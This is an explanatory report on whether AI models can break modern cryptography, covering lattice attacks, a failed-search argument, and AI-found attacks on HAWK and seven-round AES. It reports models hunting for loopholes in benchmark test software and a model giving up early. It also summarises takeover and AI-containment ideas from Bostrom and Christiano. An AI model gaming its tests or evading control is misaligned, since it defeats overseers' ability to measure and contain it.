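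The other line of work began in 2022 with SALSA, an attack by Emily Wenger and colleagues on the noisy equations behind lattice cryptography. They trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to recover the secret from many such equations. SALSA could solve for up to 128 unknowns, but only if no more than four were ones and the rest were zeros. Follow-up attacks reached 350 unknowns in 2023 and 1,024 in 2024. The smallest version of ML-KEM has only 512, but the later attacks also relied on secrets made of ones and zeros, mostly zeros. ML-KEM's secrets take a wider range of values, and most of those values are not zero, which makes the problem far harder.

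So the argument has held up well against networks that learn from ciphertexts, but it doesn't apply to a model that reads a cipher's design and reasons about it. The attack on SpoC, for example, used no statistics. The models found that the cipher skips its first scrambling step if the message and the data sent with it are both empty. An attacker who requests one empty encryption and one encryption of a single block can therefore use those two ciphertexts to work out the cipher's entire internal state after just one scrambling step. Anyone can run that step backwards to reveal the key.

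In a test by Fluri and colleagues, AI models seemed to reason about an attack rather than repeat one they had read about, but they still fell short of the best specialists. The test used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Human researchers published the efficient attack on it in May 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of the models tested. The task was to recover a secret by running AIMer's core function on it with different public settings. Mythos 5 did this with only 25 settings, using a cancellation trick, but no model reproduced the main method in the human paper, which is a stronger attack.

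A reasoning model still needs some regularity in a cipher to exploit. If a cipher has none of any kind, neither a mathematician nor a neural network can break it. Aumasson's argument about structure addresses whether such regularities exist, and the statistical argument adds little to it.

### What a failed search shows

Nobody can prove that a cipher has no weakness, so doubters also point to capable models that looked for one and failed. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts this, together with Anthropic's supporting theoretical results, as "meaningful evidence" for unstructured lattices. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) says even the quantum algorithm that Anthropic did find is reassuring, because it shows that AI companies are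 examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that "this is the best they found".

How reassuring a failure is depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a practical attack exists, and m the probability that the search would miss it. After a failed search, the probability that an attack exists is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose the probability p that a practical attack on AES exists is 10%, and let m be the chance that a search would miss it. In CryptanalysisBench, the strongest model, Mythos 5, failed on 7 of the 49 schemes with known practical breaks, so m was one in seven. If m were the same for AES, a failed search would cut the probability from 10% to 1.6%. But an undiscovered attack on AES would surely be much harder to find than those breaks were. If m is 90%, a failed search would cut the probability only to about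 9%.

Several of the benchmark's results suggest that m is often high. No model broke SIKE, even though the laptop attack on it was already public. The models failed on some schemes with known breaks, and in most of those cases they identified the right weakness but ran out of time before they had working code. On full-strength schemes, most models concluded that the cryptography was secure and spent the rest of their budget looking for loopholes in the test software. The hours spent would, on their own, greatly overstate how much cryptanalysis the models did.

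The search on AES had a similar problem at first. Claude reported that it had found nothing because such a heavily studied cipher had no easy weaknesses left to find. Anthropic's researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems too early, and later told it to stop looking for easy results. Claude then found the improved seven-round attack. If Anthropic had published the first result, outsiders might have taken it as evidence that AES was strong, when it mostly showed that the model hadn't tried.

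The later search is better evidence because Anthropic described the effort, which took about a week, produced a billion tokens (pieces of text) and cost roughly $100,000. That is enough to suggest that seven-round attacks don't extend easily to the full cipher, though a state could spend far more.

Without such details, a reader has to guess m. If a search is equally likely to have been serious (m = 50%) or perfunctory (m close to 100%), the average is about 75%, and the failure lowers a 10% estimate to 7.7%. Guessing is harder when the method is unpublished, because nobody else can tell which ideas the model tried. CIRG has therefore asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Outsiders can't easily get this information themselves. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because the models' safeguards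 blocked the work, and could test Mythos 5 only through their collaborators at Anthropic.

Silence is even weaker evidence, because a company that had found a dangerous attack would also keep quiet. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) offered a reason to suspect that AI companies were not withholding encryption breakthroughs. Four days later, the US government announced that AI companies had disclosed some to it. Bellovin draws a more careful inference from the NSA's advice that month, which still accepted RSA. To him, this suggests that AI has made no progress on factoring, or possibly that AI has proved factoring hard. The first seems more likely, but the NSA would have given much the same advice if AI had made modest progress that left today's longer keys safe.

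### How far the doubters moved in 2026

In July, Aumasson was confident that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme. That prediction is broader than the title of his post suggests, and it would include public-key schemes. Most of his reasons concern symmetric cryptography, however, and the most important one doesn't apply to public-key schemes. These schemes need mathematical structure because the private key has to undo what anyone can do with the public key, and designers can't hide that relationship by adding rounds. They can use longer keys, which protect against a somewhat better attack but may not protect against a fundamentally better one.

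In the July passage that Aumasson quotes, Green wrote that many more hours of raw intelligence probably wouldn't magically untangle symmetric ciphers. By October he had become more worried, and Schneier described his recent posts as rather pessimistic about AI's potential to vastly outperform humans against both symmetric and public-key ciphers. Schneier was more optimistic, and remained so at the end of November. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) stresses that a result can astonish cryptographers without letting anybody read real traffic, and says that designers assume breakthroughs will come. He also guessed from the membership of CIRG that any surprises would be in public-key cryptography.

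The lattice results mildly support this. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing, and thinks a rushed change is more likely to expose their data than the new algorithm is. He notes that the best practical attacks ignore the extra symmetry that the new algorithm exploits.

The news about elliptic curves was a bigger blow to the skeptics' case. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded from the NSA's advice on December 2 that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and began planning to drop them from key exchange wherever he had the authority. If Valsorda is right, Aumasson's prediction about established schemes failed, or came close to failing, within about four months. Aumasson's prediction about AES and BLAKE3 is unaffected, because Valsorda's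 reading of the advice implicates no symmetric cipher or hash function.

Other prominent cryptographers were calmer in public. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, saw no immediate threat but thought nobody should dismiss Anthropic's lattice result. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. She does not think the companies' findings show that current encryption is failing, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026).

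It is hard to know how representative these views are. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that academic cryptographers have said little about the unpublished findings. As he understands it, those who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they spoke. A count of public opinions from December therefore mostly measures what cryptographers believed without seeing the strongest evidence.

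## The argument that superhuman mathematicians could break it

The case for concern doesn't depend on any particular attack. Cryptographers built today's schemes to withstand human mathematicians, and the schemes now face something better. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary from September, gives the fullest version, which is mainly about public-key cryptography. Spelled out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

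1. The security of encryption rests on assumptions that nobody has proved.
2. Few people have looked for attacks, so the search has been limited.
3. AI is now better than human mathematicians at finding proofs and algorithms.
4. Faster attacks exist to be found.
5. Some of them would work on real keys at a price somebody could pay.
6. Defenders could not replace the broken schemes in time.

There is good evidence for the first three claims. The fourth is harder to support because it is about mathematics itself, so evidence about how clever AI is can't establish it.

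### What writers on AI risk expected

Broken ciphers hardly feature in some of the best-known scenarios that writers on AI risk imagined long before 2026, in which machines outthink humanity. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humanity puzzles over a pattern of flickering stars and the intelligence that might lie behind it. The story is about how much a clever mind can infer from very little data. That intuition applies poorly to ciphers, because their designers try to make the output useless to anyone without the key, however clever.

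Nick Bostrom came closer in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which listed hacking among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter, the AI would use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. This could include cryptanalysis, but the list gives the uses of hacking and doesn't specify the methods.

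Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could defeat humanity without superhuman abilities. In his scenario, several hundred million AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person, could recruit human allies, earn money and find security holes in the servers that run them. He thought such holes were widespread and that reasonably competent people could find many of them, in which case an AI would have little need to break a cipher.

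In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (December 2010), Paul Christiano proposed using encryption to contain a superintelligence, and he expected the cryptography to hold. His design relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while both the program and its results stay encrypted. The AI would run inside the encryption, and its operators would keep the secret key well away from it. They would decrypt a single bit, which would show whether the AI had produced something that passed an automatic safety test, and would release the product only if it had. If the AI could affect the outside world in any way a computer could detect, somebody could use that effect to tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which the encryption is supposed to make impossible.

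Christiano worried about side channels, such as radiation from the computer that handles the key, and he conceded that the safety test was a weak point. But he was confident about the mathematics, and wrote in the comments that the quarantine would work "unless my computational assumptions are incorrect". The main assumption was that a certain lattice problem is hard, and a superhuman mathematician might show that it isn't. Craig Gentry's original homomorphic scheme, which Christiano cited, used structured lattices, and Anthropic became less confident in those after its results of November 2026. Christiano assumed a superintelligence and still expected it to fail to solve the lattice problem, so his disagreement with a modern pessimist isn't really about how clever the AI is.

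### Unproved assumptions and a limited search

Public-key cryptography rests on unproved assumptions. Some ciphers have been proved secure. The one-time pad, for example, combines each message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. But the two sides have to share the whole key beforehand, so it doesn't help a customer visiting a bank's website for the first time. An unproved assumption can also be true. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

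The claim about limited search also looks sound, with some reservations. The Cryptology ePrint Archive, where researchers post much of the field's new work, received about 2,300 papers in 2025. AI Frontiers infers that the field has a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. This count leaves out intelligence agencies, which employ many mathematicians and publish very little. It also understates the work on factoring, which number theorists study for its own sake.

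AI can extend the search cheaply. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released on October 6 took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. At the higher price, $10 million would pay for 10,000 attempts at one problem. Attempts by a single model would overlap heavily, so they would be less useful than 10,000 attempts by people with different training, but no branch of cryptanalysis has ever had close to that many people.

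AI Frontiers adds that cryptanalysis suits the way laboratories train their models. An attack either recovers the key or doesn't, so a computer can score every attempt. Developers can also start the model on weakened ciphers and strengthen them as it improves. This should work well up to a point, but on a full-strength cipher every attempt scores zero until one succeeds, so the model has to rely on skills it learned from easier versions. An attack that breaks seven rounds of AES may not help against ten.

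### AI's record in mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge published millions of lines of code to verify it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

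RSA also depends on prime numbers, but the proof doesn't weaken it. An attacker can recover a key without proving that the method always works. Anyone with a factoring method that relied on the Riemann hypothesis could have assumed the hypothesis and run the method years ago. The proof matters here because it shows what AI can do.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of problem, VP and VNP, are different, as the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have many more terms, but the two quantities still differ only in their minus signs. Those signs allow shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications needed for the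 determinant grows only as a fixed power of the grid's width, n. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n steps, and the new proofs show that no fixed power of n will ever be enough. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had long regarded proving that VP and VNP differ as a warm-up for proving that P and NP differ.

These successes were part of a much larger wave. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, describes AI as newly superhuman at solving open problems. Within a few months, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens. A few years earlier, such models couldn't reliably multiply. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release alone covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as judged by AI systems. Only 78 of its 372 results (21%) are counterexamples.

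This split is relevant to cryptography because a new attack is a kind of counterexample. A single fast attack refutes the claim that a scheme has none. Most of the October results are general proofs, which suggests that AI can do more than find counterexamples. If it could only find counterexamples, it could break cryptographers' schemes but never prove one secure.

AI also applies ideas from one field to another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Applying ideas across fields can also produce attacks on cryptography. The attack that broke SIKE in 2022 used a theorem about curves that a pure mathematician had published in 1997.

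AI in late 2026 can fairly be described as better than human mathematicians, but it still fails on most of the hard problems that humans haven't solved. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems to get those 372 results, a success rate of around 9%. OpenAI had reported 45% in an earlier announcement, so the rate probably depends a lot on which problems people choose. It summarized the model's attempts for only ten of the problems, so outsiders know very little about how the model fails.

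### Whether the faster attacks exist

Let q be the probability that a fast attack on some scheme exists, and f the probability that AI would find it if it did. The probability that AI breaks the scheme is then q × f. AI's record in mathematics is mostly evidence about f. If q is 5%, raising f from 10% to 100% raises the probability of a break from 0.5% to 5%, which is the limit however good AI becomes at mathematics.

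Westerbaan (2023) made this point before the results of 2026, in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, a discussion on NIST's post-quantum forum. He accepted that cryptographers had missed tricks and misjudged how much work an attack would take, but thought some problems might not have a much faster solution, in which case "even future AI won't make a difference". *The Structure of Opacity*, an undated essay, makes the same argument about superintelligence in general. It says a superintelligence would find the shortcuts that exist but "could not conjure the ones that don't", and couldn't always tell in advance whether a shortcut existed.

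A stronger mathematician might even prove that a problem has no fast solution. The VP and VNP proofs are results of this kind, and Aaronson (2026) picked out several more from the October release. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another shows that no algorithm, fast or slow, can decide in every case whether polynomial equations have a solution in fractions.

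Encryption doesn't rely on any of those problems, however, and proofs about the ones it does rely on will be harder to find than attacks. A proof that factoring has no polynomial-time method would also prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open question. A result called the natural proofs barrier shows that if strong enough ciphers exist, a broad family of techniques cannot prove results such as P ≠ NP. Aaronson thinks the VP and VNP proofs avoid this barrier through diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something guaranteed to differ from everything on a list. Attacks face no such barrier. For the next few years, then, AI seems more likely to break a scheme or report a failed search than to prove a scheme secure.

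The record in mathematics is indirect evidence about q. If AI keeps finding fast methods where experts expected none, the experts' sense of which problems are hard deserves less trust. For example, Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ fell slightly, from 97% to 95%, after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about the minimum time needed to solve certain problems. It rose back to 96% after the VP and VNP proofs.

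The value of q must also vary a lot between schemes. AI Frontiers quotes Schneier's remark that public-key cryptography is "all number theory, and potentially vulnerable to more mathematically inclined aliens", whereas he couldn't imagine even aliens breaking all symmetric ciphers. Lattice schemes differ from each other in a similar way. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking, when NIST chose structured lattices, why people didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to admit a clever algorithm. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Anthropic's quantum algorithm then turned out to work on structured lattice problems, while the generic ones apparently remain unbroken. This is only one case, but it supports the idea that attackers will find more weaknesses in schemes with more structure. The doubters rely on the same idea when they defend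 AES.

### The argument from luck

Aaronson's version of the argument doesn't depend on predicting which scheme will fail. In *Every call* (Aaronson 2026), a November 27 post written as a phone call with a financial journalist, he says it would be "astonishing" good luck if all current cryptographic protocols survived the new AI mathematicians "without a scratch".

This argument is persuasive because someone can be confident in each hardness assumption and still expect at least one to fail. If the world relies on ten independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty assumptions, it is about 12%.

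Real assumptions aren't independent. Several widely used schemes rely on closely related problems, so one idea might damage a whole group of them. This dependence makes it more likely that everything survives, because there are fewer separate chances of failure, but it also makes any failure worse.

The larger problem is that a result can count as a scratch without having any practical use. Three days after that post, Anthropic published its lattice algorithm, which plainly counts as one and so bears out the argument from luck, but doesn't help anyone read encrypted messages. Aaronson called it a huge development in cryptanalysis but no imminent danger, partly because the affected schemes are apparently not used on their own. He also warned that later work very often shrinks the sort of constant factors that make the algorithm impractical.

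A practical break of something important is a much stronger claim, and luck alone doesn't support it. Mowshowitz quotes Aaronson making such a claim on November 25, predicting that some of the algorithms the laboratories were keeping to themselves would break deployed cryptosystems. But in the post two days later, Aaronson said he had no specific information about such a break, only rumours that he felt forced to take seriously.

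### What a proof that P differs from NP would settle

A proof that P ≠ NP may not be far off. On November 24, Aaronson wondered whether it would come the next day, the next month or in a year. Such a proof would not show that encryption is safe, though many people will probably assume it does. In *Every call*, Aaronson explains that P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for cryptography based on hard problems, and he refers to five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995.

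| World | What is true there | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or near enough: if a computer can check answers quickly, it can find them quickly | No encryption based on hard problems |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but it is hard to come across one | The same |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are common, but nobody can make one along with its answer | The same |
| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key encryption is impossible | Symmetric ciphers, hash functions and signatures |
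| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Everything |

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only the simplest form of Algorithmica. It would show that some cases of some problems are hard, but a cipher needs nearly every random key to be hard to find. Half of all whole numbers, for example, are even, so 2 is an obvious factor. RSA works only because its users know how to pick numbers that seem hard to factor. They also know the factors of the numbers they pick, whereas in Pessiland nobody can generate a hard problem along with its solution.

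AI Frontiers treats Minicrypt as the most worrying possibility. It suggests that any mathematical structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also be clean enough to let an eavesdropper work it out. Its evidence is a list of public-key schemes that researchers have broken or weakened. The list is suggestive, but many such schemes were new, and other public-key schemes have held up for decades. Even if AI broke every public-key scheme now in use, a secure one might still be discovered later, though the immediate disruption to services such as online banking would be much the same either way.

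A proof of P ≠ NP would leave other gaps as well. P is the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently, so the proof would not rule out quantum attacks such as Shor's algorithm. It would not apply to AES-128 either, because P versus NP is about how work grows as problems get larger, and AES-128 has a fixed size. Factoring might still be easy even if the hardest problems in NP are not.

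A proof that P ≠ NP might also set a very low minimum on the work an attacker must do. Anthropic's lower bound for the permanent grows roughly like 2 raised to the power (log n)^(4/3), which eventually overtakes every fixed power of n, but slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring constants that nobody has worked out, it doesn't overtake n^3 until n passes 2^27, or about 134 million. At n = 2,048 the bound is about 23 million steps, which a machine doing a trillion steps a second would finish in 23 microseconds. Computing the permanent probably takes far more steps than that, but nobody has proved it. A proof of P ≠ NP with a similar bound would be a major theorem, but it wouldn't guarantee that the keys people use are secure.

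### Real keys and slow replacements

A faster attack is a practical threat only if it is fast enough to use. Aaronson wrote in an update to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), his post about OpenAI's October release, that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, points out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor presented his algorithm. That is limited reassurance, because Shor's algorithm needs a quantum computer more powerful than any yet built, while a new attack that runs on ordinary computers could be used as soon as somebody wrote the code.

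AI Frontiers supports the final premise with a NIST estimate that new algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If AI broke schemes faster than that, public-key encryption could become unusable in practice even if a secure scheme existed. Matthew Green was more hopeful in July (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, because organizations were already changing their algorithms and could still choose different ones, unless AI undermines all the hard problems at once or we live in Minicrypt.

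Defenders will have the same AI mathematicians as attackers. In the 2023 discussion on NIST's forum, Thomas Braun suggested asking a future version of ChatGPT for primitives that nobody could break except by trying every key. It might well produce good candidates, but unless it could also prove them secure, people would have to trust them for the same reason they trust RSA, which is that attempts to break it have failed.

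## Attacks AI has found on particular schemes

Most early work on AI cryptanalysis dealt with toy ciphers or greatly simplified problems. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that specialists took more seriously, one on the signature scheme HAWK and one on seven-round AES. Its Claude Mythos Preview model found both, each in about a week and with roughly $100,000 of model use. The HAWK attack ended the scheme's chances of becoming a US standard. The AES attack requires far too much computation for anyone to run.

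### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK's designers proposed it in 2022 as a fast, compact post-quantum signature. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) lists it among the nine schemes that reached the third round of a competition for additional signature standards. HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme of the nine, and NIST remarked on its "relatively novel security assumptions".

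HAWK hides an ordinary lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates. The private key is a basis, a set of arrows that can reach every point of the grid by adding and subtracting copies of them. The public key gives the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, but not their directions. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the private arrows are (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key then gives their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3, which fixes the angle. An attacker wants to find the grid's arrows of length 1, and here a little trial and error is enough. The first arrow minus the second has squared length 5 − 2×3 + 2 = 1, and the first minus twice the second has squared length 5 − 4×3 + 4×2 = 1.

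Trial and error is infeasible in higher dimensions. HAWK-256, a small version the designers published as a challenge, uses 512 dimensions, and HAWK-512, the smallest version meant for real use, uses 1,024.

A symmetry of a lattice is a way of moving it so that every point lands on a lattice point, as a quarter turn does with a square grid. Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice are obvious from its construction but don't help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in a paper also called *HAWK*, showed that anyone who knew a less obvious one could recover the key by solving a problem of half the size, which would halve the number of security bits. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry from the public key.

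Straznickas and Weis explain how to find one in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. (SVP, the shortest vector problem, is the task of finding the shortest arrow between two distinct points of a lattice.) The entries of a HAWK key are polynomials in a symbol ζ. The attack uses the fact that replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power, so that 3 + 2ζ + 5ζ² becomes 3 − 2ζ + 5ζ².

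1. Call the private key B and its flipped copy B′. Some matrix V turns one into the other, so that BV = B′. The attacker knows neither B nor V.
2. V must nevertheless satisfy two sets of linear equations, and the attacker can compute every coefficient in them from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
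3. The attacker searches the new lattice for its shortest vectors. For HAWK-256 there are 258 of them, all equally short, and a simple check for odd and even entries picks out V and its negative.
4. V supplies the missing symmetry. The method of van Gent and Pulles then produces the private key, or an equivalent key that signs just as well.

The third step takes most of the computation, because finding shortest vectors gets exponentially harder as the dimension grows. In 2023, Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, published an algorithm that breaks the search into smaller ones. The largest of these has 129 dimensions for HAWK-256, down from 211 in the best earlier attack, and 257 for HAWK-512, down from 452.

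Earlier attacks on this type of problem had all used a different flip, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. That flip leads to a larger lattice and saves much less. In its second-round report, NIST had encouraged more analysis of HAWK's assumptions but said that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the number system HAWK uses.

### How badly the attack damaged HAWK

Anthropic says the work needed to attack HAWK-256 fell from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, though the paper's table gives the starting figure as 2^62. A single search fell from 2^74 gates to 2^52. The exponents depend on what counts as a step, but the attack takes millions of times less computation by either measure.

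Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack. They generated two HAWK-256 keys with the designers' software and recovered both, and every attempt worked. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code that Anthropic released should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The attack breaks HAWK-256 completely, and anyone with such a server can repeat it, but HAWK-256 is a deliberately weakened version of the scheme.

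The old estimate for breaking HAWK-512 was 2^150 gates, and nobody has tried the new attack on it. Straznickas and Weis prove that 2^108 gates are enough, and a less rigorous estimate, made with the designers' own methods, gives about 2^81. If the HAWK-256 run is a fair guide to a server's speed, the same machine would take about 30 trillion years to compute 2^108 gates and about 200,000 years to compute 2^81. A rich state could conceivably afford 200,000 such servers, which would finish the smaller computation in a year. Both figures leave out memory access, which would make the attack harder. The attack is therefore at least a theoretical break of HAWK-512, and it may not be very far from a practical one.

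Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) reports that they withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after the attack was published, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page confirms the withdrawal. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security, but its main attraction was its efficiency. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says the designers knowingly pushed for speed and "went one step too far". He says HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete.

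The attack seems to affect only HAWK. It depends on the way HAWK builds its public key, so it does not work on Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardizing. It also does not affect ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Anthropic's later quantum algorithm for structured lattices is a separate result.

### How much of the HAWK attack was AI's work

The person running the experiment had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic says the human help was mostly project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Several copies of Mythos read the literature, ran calculations and sent each other messages. Two of them looked into the crucial idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after discussion they agreed that they had an attack.

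Human cryptographers had already done much of the work. Van Gent thinks in hindsight that he and Pulles were one modest step away. Ducas says three or four earlier attacks came very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. On July 30, Mureau and Pellet-Mary posted another new attack in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), which needs searches in about 385 dimensions for HAWK-512. It is weaker than Anthropic's attack, which needs 257, but it also improves on the previous proven method, which needed 513.

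Ducas concludes that the last step is often the easier one, because by then researchers know where they want to go. This seems a fair judgement of who deserves credit, but it is less reassuring about security, because a scheme fails when somebody takes the last step, however small. The episode suggests that AI is good at finding schemes one step from failure, and that its operator need not know much about the scheme. Without AI, HAWK might have fallen within days or months anyway. The more lasting change is that a non-specialist with $100,000 found the attack before the specialists did.

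### Seven rounds of AES

The second attack improves on one that Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published in 2013. Both are meet-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker works forwards from the input and backwards from the output and looks for a match in between. Here the attacker splits the seven rounds into a core of four, with one round before it and two after.

An attacker can exploit a weakness in the core by building a table in advance. Each entry lists one byte of the core's output for each of 256 inputs that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value. A random function could produce any of 2^2048 such lists, but the core's four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200, as Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed in 2008. Later researchers found ways to use a much smaller table. The attacker then guesses enough bytes of the key to undo the outer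 rounds, works out the list from real ciphertexts and looks it up. If the list is in the table, the guess is almost certainly right.

The 2013 attack has to guess nine bytes of the key. Since a byte has 256 possible values, each extra byte multiplies the number of guesses by 256. Nasr and Carlini describe in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* how Mythos eliminated one of the nine. It found a fingerprint of the list that stays the same whatever the value of that byte, so one lookup replaces 256.

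The trick resembles comparing temperatures without knowing the units. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 in Fahrenheit, but on both scales the second gap is twice the first. AES's substitution table, or S-box, has a neat algebraic definition. It replaces each byte with its inverse (the equivalent of 1/x in a number system with 256 elements) and then applies a fixed transformation. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a blog post that walks through the result, gives the consequence as a formula. Once the attacker inverts the entries in the precomputed list, the corresponding entries on the other side are

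s²v + s,

where v is the inverted entry, s is an unknown byte shared by the whole list, and the addition is XOR. That is a change of scale and a shift, as with temperatures, so suitable ratios cancel out s. Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir had used a simpler version of this idea in 2010 to eliminate a different byte. That byte only shuffled the list, so they ignored the order of the entries.

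Removing the guess should make the attack 256 times faster, but computing the fingerprint in the obvious way adds enough work to cancel the gain. Mythos found shortcuts that reduced the work for each table entry from about 2^19 lookups to about 2^8.6, and a second kind of fingerprint that takes less work to begin with. The total falls from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, which is 200 to 800 times less work, depending on how one counts.

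The attack is still unusable in practice. It needs the encryptions of about 2^105 blocks of data chosen by the attacker, all under the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* calculates that transmitting that much data at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years. Faster computation wouldn't shorten that time, and the full cipher has three more rounds. On the scale of breaks, the result is a theoretical attack on reduced rounds.

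*The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also improves the 2013 attack. It was submitted on July 29, one day after Anthropic's announcement, but it contains three new techniques, so the work was presumably under way well before then. It relies on the same inversion step in the S-box, and says that the usefulness of this step for this sort of attack had "surprisingly remained unexamined". As with HAWK, AI reached a result that human experts were close to. But the idea had been available for 13 years in the most studied cipher, which suggests that those experts have more to examine than they have time for.

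### Why Green rated the results so differently

Matthew Green discussed both attacks on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the day after they appeared. He called the HAWK result very meaningful, because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard and the attack produced working code. He found the AES result "much, much less interesting", though it sounds more alarming to most people, because attacks on seven rounds already existed and this one is faster only by a constant factor. He also questioned how real the speedup was, since nobody can run the attack to check.

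Green was concerned that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and that the AI had found it by applying well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else had. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, instead calls the attack "genuinely new mathematics". The paper on the attack mostly supports Green. Its lattice of solutions is new, but the main methods for searching that lattice and turning the answer into a key came from work published between 2023 and 2025. Green's reading is also more worrying for defenders. Attacks that required rare insights would stay rare, but there may be many schemes on which nobody has yet tried all the known tools.

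The two results also differ in how easily others can check them. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether the recovered key signs messages. Two stages of the AES attack are too large to run, so Nasr and Carlini had to test it in other ways. They ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key, which tested only its correctness, because building the table at that size takes far more work than trying every key. On the real seven-round cipher, they skipped the two large stages, supplied the right table entry and the right pair of inputs themselves, and recovered 50 out of 50 keys. They also verified part of the mathematics in Lean, a proof-checking language. These tests are good evidence that the parts work, and somewhat weaker evidence for the exact speedup.

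Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month on this checking, compared with about a week for the discovery. Before the checking, their main contributions were building the software Claude ran on and keeping Claude working on the target cipher, since it gave up at first and later proposed switching to another. Green expects checking to remain the bottleneck, because models produce results that only look right even more readily than real ones.

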